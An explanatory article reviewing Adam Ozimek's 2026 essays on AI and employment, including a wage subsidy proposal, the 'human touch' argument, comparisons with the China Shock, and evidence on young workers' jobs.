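Someone whose employer pays $8 an hour is $8 below the target, so they would receive a subsidy of $6.40 an hour and earn $14.40 before tax. The subsidy would arrive with each paycheck, whereas the existing Earned Income Tax Credit comes once a year, depends on annual income and gives little to people without children.

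The subsidy stops at 80 percent so that raises still have some value. If the government covered the whole gap, everyone below the target would receive $16 whatever their employer paid, and no employer would have a reason to offer more. Under the actual formula, total pay is

$$w + s(w) = 12.80 + 0.2w$$

so a worker keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar from the employer. Working more hours carries no such penalty.

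The $7.25 minimum, which matches the federal minimum wage, is meant to prevent fraud. Without it, an employer could invent a job, pay nothing and split a subsidy of $12.80 an hour with the supposed employee. Glasner and Ozimek argued that the minimum makes this unprofitable, because the largest possible subsidy is then $7, less than the employer has to pay. But the employee could hand back the $7.25, leaving the pair with $7 of public money, before taxes, for each hour of invented work. The minimum makes fraud less lucrative, but the government would still have to police it.

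For someone working 2,000 hours a year, the subsidy would cost $12,800 at a wage of $8 and $6,400 at $12. Glasner and Ozimek compared these costs with $154,000 for each job created by stricter "Buy American" rules and $900,000 for each job created by steel tariffs. The comparison understates the cost of each new job under their proposal, since the subsidy would also go to millions of people who already have jobs. If one in ten recipients at $12 an hour were newly employed, each additional job would cost $64,000 a year.

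They left the total net cost an open question. For a rough sense of scale, if the 21 million workers earning below $16 an hour averaged $12 and all worked full time, the government would pay out about $134 billion a year. Part-time work would lower that figure, and new workers would raise it. They noted that the program would expand automatically if AI pushed people into lower-paid jobs.

### How much employers would capture

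Many readers asked whether employers would cut pay and let the government make up the difference. One commenter on the Economic Innovation Group newsletter imagined a worker who earns $14.25 today. The employer lowers the wage to $7.25 and the government adds $7, so the worker still gets $14.25.

The Economic Innovation Group's *How to end low-wage work forever, Part 2* replied that workers would still feel a cut. If an employer lowered pay from $10 to $8 an hour, the worker's total pay, including the subsidy, would fall from $14.80 to $14.40, and a competitor could hire that person away. But these numbers also support the critics' case, because the employer saves $2 an hour while the worker loses only 40 cents and taxpayers cover the other $1.60.

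EIG conceded that employers could pay lower wages as the subsidy drew more people into work, but expected workers' total pay, including the subsidy, to stay above its old level. Standard supply and demand analysis supports this expectation where employers compete hard for workers. The outcome is less certain in towns with few employers, the places Ozimek worries about most.

The subsidy may weaken the mechanism behind Ozimek's case for dynamism. It would shrink the difference in hourly pay between a $12 job and an $8 job from $4 to 80 cents, so workers would gain less by switching and firms would find it harder to attract them with better wages. EIG predicted more competition instead, because total pay would be bunched close to $16 and employers that used to pay very different wages would have to compete for the same people. Glasner and Ozimek did not estimate how much of the subsidy workers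 would keep.

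## The 2026 essays on AI and jobs

Ozimek's colleagues were writing about AI before he was. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG) newsletter had carried posts on the subject since June 2025, many by Nathan Goldschlag, EIG's research director. That August, Goldschlag and Sarah Eckhardt reported no clear signs of disruption from AI. Ozimek's first essay in the series appeared on February 9, 2026, and by June he had written or co-written four.

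Ozimek has named two influences. One is the player piano, which dates from the 1890s and plays from a roll of punched paper. He was fascinated that people still earn a living playing the piano 130 years later, and he thought a good way to approach AI was to ask which jobs could have been automated long ago but weren't. The other is James Bessen, an economist who studies what happens to demand when automation makes something cheaper. Ozimek recommended him to listeners of an Economic Innovation Group podcast.

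A simple version of Bessen's argument assumes that labor is the only cost. Let *a* be the hours of work needed for one unit of a product, so that the price *p* falls in step with *a*. Let *ε* measure how strongly sales *Q* respond to price. Total hours of work *L* are then

$$L = aQ, \qquad Q \propto p^{-\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{so} \quad L \propto a^{1-\varepsilon}$$

If a machine halves the work per unit and *ε* is 1.5, employment rises by 41 percent, because customers buy so much more. If *ε* is 0.5, employment falls by 29 percent. How much of a job a machine can do therefore does not by itself determine whether there will be fewer such jobs.

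### Jobs that outlived their automation

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities. The same article describes economists as quite skeptical of mass joblessness, so Ozimek's optimism is more common in his profession than among the public.

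He set out his reasons in Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*. By "human touch" he means the value customers place on a service because a person provides it. Recorded music has competed with live musicians for over a century. When films with sound arrived in the late 1920s, musicians campaigned against "canned music". Their jobs in cinemas did vanish, but the United States now has over 200,000 musicians and composers, more than at any time since 1850.

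Waiters are his other main example. In 2013 the restaurant chain Chili's introduced tablets that let customers order and pay at the table, and thousands of restaurants now have them. There are still 1.9 million waiters, slightly below the peak, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects a decline of only 1 percent over the next decade. Olive Garden provides both a tablet and a waiter, which Ozimek took as a sign that the waiter adds something the tablet doesn't. He also pointed to the 67,500 travel agents and 3.2 million cashiers still working.

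These totals don't account for population growth. One reader of the Economic Innovation Group newsletter calculated that since 1900 the population had grown more than four and a half times and the number of musicians only two and a half times. By that calculation, there are a little over half as many musicians per person as in 1900. Ozimek also gave no figures for musicians' earnings, so his count can't show whether the work supports them as well as it once did.

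The waiters are weaker evidence than Ozimek suggested. He wrote that their job had "on paper" been fully automated for over a decade, but a tablet takes orders and payments and does not carry plates or clear tables. Self-checkout is similar because it shifts the cashier's work to the customer, and some shoppers may choose a cashier to avoid doing that work. The pianist in a hotel bar is his best example because a machine can do the whole job.

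Ozimek then conjectured that the human touch is a normal good, something people buy more of as their income rises. Richer people eat at restaurants with more attentive service and buy watches and suits from trained salespeople. If AI makes the country richer, demand for such work should grow. He acknowledged that evidence was hard to find.

Even if he is right, demand could still fall. Another reader observed that horses were a normal good in 1880 and are one today, but there are far fewer of them. At any given time, richer people buy more riding, but cars replaced horses for most other purposes. Recordings similarly reduced demand for live music by more than rising incomes increased it, at least per person. So the conjecture is a reason to expect some human work to survive, but it isn't enough to predict how much.

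### What he would do if AI proves disruptive

Ozimek did not think the human touch would protect everyone. In many jobs customers don't care who does the work, and in others a machine's lower price or higher quality matters more to them, as with factory-made furniture. He thought serious harm was most likely if change came so fast that workers who lost one career to automation soon lost the next one too. He told the Economic Innovation Group that disruption on that scale was possible but "not my base case".

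He would respond first by redistributing income. He called this a political problem rather than an economic one, since the growth that made some people rich would also pay for the transfers. One reader called this ridiculous, given how much opposition even modest redistribution faces in the United States. Ozimek later argued that slow progress for ordinary workers had already produced waves of populism on the left and right, so he doubted that a democracy would leave most people behind for long.

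Because Ozimek believes work matters to people beyond the pay, he would also extend the wage subsidy he had designed with Ben Glasner. A subsidy adds to existing demand for workers, but it can do little if employers want nobody at all. That makes the human touch important to his argument, since it is his reason for thinking employers will still want some people.

In the February interview, Ozimek said that AI could not cause widespread white-collar unemployment without also causing very rapid growth. That growth, he said, would be enough to pay for a wage subsidy that raised pay to $40 an hour. Four days later, in the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, he and Goldschlag gave reasons to doubt that AI would bring such growth.

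They started from a model by the economist Paul Romer in which the growth rate *g* depends on the number of researchers *H* and their efficiency *δ*:

$$g = \delta H$$

The share of inventors in the US workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, yet productivity growth stayed weak, so AI may not make growth soar even if it amounts to millions of extra researchers. One possible explanation is that ideas have become harder to find. But Goldschlag and four co-authors had found in company data that firms were getting at least as many ideas per dollar of research as before and still turning them into growth, while some other force slowed all firms down. Goldschlag and Ozimek suggested that ideas might be spreading more slowly between companies, that the labor force was growing more slowly, or that large firms were using political influence to hold off competitors. They concluded that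 AI's ideas might do little for growth without more economic dynamism.

The two essays are compatible if the bottlenecks slow job losses as much as they slow growth. But AI could also replace many office workers and save their employers a modest amount, while the rest of the economy grew no faster than before. The government would then have to support many people without a windfall to pay for it. Ozimek has not said what he would do in that case.

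### Measuring the two shocks

Some economists have compared AI with the China Shock, the lasting job losses in some US workplaces and towns caused by the rapid growth of Chinese imports in the 1990s and 2000s. Most economists had expected the displaced workers to find other jobs. Ozimek, who was in graduate school for part of that time, says he made the same mistake. He thinks it has made experts too gloomy about AI, as he, Goldschlag and Jason Harrison argued in June 2026 in the Economic Innovation Group's *AI versus the China Shock*.

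They adapted a measure from the economist David Autor and his co-authors. For each industry, they calculated the increase in Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007 as a share of the industry's output, then assigned that figure to every worker in the industry. The increase was 77 percentage points in footwear and 70 in toys and sporting goods, but zero for 82 percent of workers. They based their comparison on the roughly 5 percent of workers, or 6 million people, in industries where it was 15 points or more.

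For AI, they used the exposure measure that Daniel Rock had helped develop in a 2024 paper with Tyna Eloundou and others. Human experts and an early version of GPT-4 assessed whether AI, possibly with extra software, could cut the time each task takes by at least half. An occupation's AI exposure is the share of its tasks that meet this threshold. Nobody knows what level of exposure puts a job at risk, so Ozimek and his co-authors tried several cutoffs. Fewer than 1 percent of workers are in occupations where at least 90 percent of tasks are exposed, and 27 percent are in occupations where at least half are.

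| | Most exposed to Chinese imports | At least half of tasks exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of workforce | About 5% | 27% |
| High school education or less | More than half | 17% |
| Advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
| In the top third of earners | About a third | 43% |
| Exposure in the ten most exposed commuting zones | 5.8 times the average | 1.2 times the average |

A commuting zone is a group of counties that forms one local labor market. With higher cutoffs for AI exposure, the exposed workers are even better educated and better paid. The difference in education also remains when each group is compared with the workforce of its own time.

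The essay describes exposed tasks as ones that can be "done by AI", which is a stronger claim than the exposure test supports. A lawyer who drafts a contract in half the time with AI still has to draft it. The authors accept that exposure doesn't necessarily lead to job loss, and cite Bessen's work on demand as one reason.

The less educated part of the AI group is also larger than its percentage suggests. On the broadest definition, the AI group is 27 percent of the workforce, and 17 percent of it has no more than a high school education, which is 4.6 percent of all workers. By the essay's figures, about 58 percent of the China group had no more than a high school education, but they were only about 3 percent of the workforce at the time. Less educated workers exposed to AI are therefore a larger share of the workforce than those exposed to Chinese imports were, and AI also exposes many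 more graduates.

### Who recovered, and why

The main evidence is how manufacturing workers at different wages fared. Over 16 years, low-wage workers in the industries most exposed to imports lost the equivalent of 1.2 years of their initial earnings, compared with similar workers elsewhere. Middle-wage workers lost much less, and the best-paid third lost essentially nothing. Well-paid workers tended to leave early for other firms and industries, while many low-paid workers stayed until the mass layoffs.

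Other shocks followed the same pattern. The economist Danny Yagan found that the workers who earned the most before the Great Recession were the least likely to be out of work in 2015. Better-educated workers also coped better with the decline of coal mining. The pattern extends to places. San Jose, California, was among the areas most exposed to Chinese competition but did well, which Ozimek credits to its educated population. He gives the same explanation for Raleigh.

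In Economic Innovation Group's *AI Shock vs the China Shock* (2026), the podcast that accompanied the essay, Garcia asked whether educated workers would adapt as well to a shock that affected them in particular. Ozimek cited evidence from other shocks and said that such workers have "better second, third, fourth, and fifth options". This doesn't fully answer the question, because an engineer who left a toy company in 2001 could move to an industry that Chinese imports did not affect, but an accountant's next best options may be other office jobs that are also exposed to AI. In February, Ozimek had himself described this danger of moving from one automated career to another.

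The argument from geography is stronger. When a factory town loses a large share of its jobs at once, its shops and restaurants lose customers, and the Federal Reserve can't cut interest rates for one town. If the same losses were spread across the country, ordinary turnover could absorb many of them, since layoffs and closures already end about 30 million jobs a year.

But exposure to AI can be evenly spread and still high. If the average zone resembled the country and the ratios applied to the shares of workers in the table, about 29 percent of workers in the ten zones hardest hit by Chinese imports would have been exposed to them, and about 32 percent of workers in the ten zones most exposed to AI would be exposed to it. Outside those ten, exposure to imports was usually far lower, while exposure to AI is nearly as high almost everywhere. Others expect the damage to be more local. Digital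 Planet's *The China shock hollowed out factory towns* identifies white-collar urban centers as the next zones of disruption and the local coffee shop as a possible casualty. That would also hurt jobs that rely on the human touch, because baristas and waiters depend on customers with office salaries.

### A faster or larger shock

Ozimek and his co-authors considered whether AI would replace far more people than imports did, within a few years. They thought this unlikely because AI needs data centers, which take time to build and already face political opposition. Prices for computing equipment were rising at the fastest pace since 1959. Ozimek said in the podcast that replacing 5 or 10 million workers would require much more computing power and make both AI and energy more expensive.

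If it happened anyway, they expected national policy to work better than it had for factory towns. Lower interest rates and government spending can support demand across a whole country, and rapid growth would create other jobs. They conceded that an overnight upheaval would be unprecedented and would make comparisons with the China Shock pointless.

The argument about computing supply is a good reason to expect job losses to be delayed, but not to expect the jobs to survive once the data centers are built. The argument about policy relies on the February essay. Lower interest rates lead people to spend more, but that creates jobs only if firms need workers to meet the extra demand. If firms can meet it with more AI, workers will benefit little, except in work where customers want a person.

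Autor, whose research supplied much of the evidence, contrasts AI with Chinese competition differently. As quoted by MIT, he said that US firms experienced Chinese competition as purely negative because it forced down the prices they could charge. AI can raise their productivity and lower prices, which makes it attractive to business but potentially more disruptive to workers. Ozimek treats the productivity gain as a cushion because growth creates demand for other workers. In Autor's view, the same gain gives every employer a reason to adopt AI, including firms that are not in trouble. Both effects are plausible, and the essay does not estimate which would be larger.

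### Young workers and junior economists

Ozimek had already looked for early signs of damage from AI in March 2026, when he and Goldschlag examined the rising unemployment rate of recent graduates in Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs*. Many people blamed AI for the rise. As Ozimek had at Moody's, he and Goldschlag preferred the employment rate to the unemployment rate. The share of all 22- to 25-year-olds with a job had fallen for those with and without degrees, and slightly more for those without. Leaving out students made little difference.

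That pattern doesn't fit the idea that AI is replacing new graduates. AI could also replace some less skilled workers, but customer service representatives made up only 2.7 percent of employed people in this age group, and data entry workers 0.2 percent. Ozimek and Goldschlag called the weakness among young workers a genuine mystery. One reader suggested that graduates who lose office jobs to AI may take jobs that usually go to people without degrees, who then can't find work. In that case AI could be hurting both groups even if it replaced only graduates.

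In August 2026, Stanford researchers published evidence that bears more directly on AI because it separates young people by occupation. They followed millions of workers through June 2026 using payroll records from ADP, whose data Ozimek had used to study aging. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed jobs was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and overall employment remained strong.

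The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cautioned that the data can't establish how much of the gap AI caused. But it found that young workers had lost ground in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers' employment had grown in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. That is what one would expect if AI does best at what schools teach. Ozimek and Goldschlag's finding that all young people were struggling could still be true, but it is no longer a good reason to think AI plays little part. The Stanford result is also relevant to the June essay, which sorted workers by education and pay, not age. A 23-year-old programmer has a degree but little of the experience that seems to protect older colleagues.

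Economics is one of the exposed fields. In the June podcast, Ozimek said he felt "augmented" rather than automated. He used AI almost every day to find research and sometimes to write exploratory code. On Glasner's advice, he had written instructions for how it should search, which improved the results. He found Claude, Anthropic's AI model, tireless but "not very creative", and thought his job was safe as long as he supplied the ideas.

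Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, is less reassuring about the people who work for someone like Ozimek. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimated that about ten people with AI could now do most of the work of the council's staff of about 35. He had worked there as a junior economist in the 1990s, tracking data and drafting memos and speeches, and he thinks AI could do 95 percent of that job. As chair, he spent most of his time briefing the president, testifying and persuading people, which AI can't do for him. He argued that whether AI can do a job depends on its mix of tasks, not on the worker's talent or rank. Junior staff at the National Economic Council, which manages the White House policy process, spend their days running meetings and building coalitions, so they may be safer than senior economists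 at the Council of Economic Advisers.

Furman estimated his figures rather than measuring them, and he reported that reactions to his view, including from friends and former colleagues, were generally negative. But his account is consistent with Ozimek's. In February, Ozimek compared AI to the research assistants he already gave work to, and in June he and Garcia agreed that Ozimek's job includes strategy, hiring and managing people. He advised young researchers to learn to write well, speak in public and build networks. The advice is sensible, and it implies that research skill alone may no longer be enough. But it doesn't address how they would acquire the judgment that Furman says he gained by doing the work AI can now do.

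### His view of an AI pause

In the February interview with the Economic Innovation Group, Garcia said he worried about people who use AI as a companion. Ozimek answered that people had misused every major technology, including books, cars and the internet, and that planning could prevent only so much of this. He did not object to thinking the problems through, but he called the idea of pausing AI research for six months "foolish" and "a fool's errand", because he thought it assumed control over big technological changes that nobody has. Garcia also opposed a pause, but said that people should try to anticipate the harms and steer away from them. Ozimek replied that accepting misuse as inevitable was a way of confronting it.

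The exchange was about misuse and social harm. Ozimek discussed risk again in June, when Garcia asked what would happen if AI and robots could do nearly everyone's job. He called this "a kind of science-fiction outcome" but would not rule it out, because technological progress is hard to forecast.
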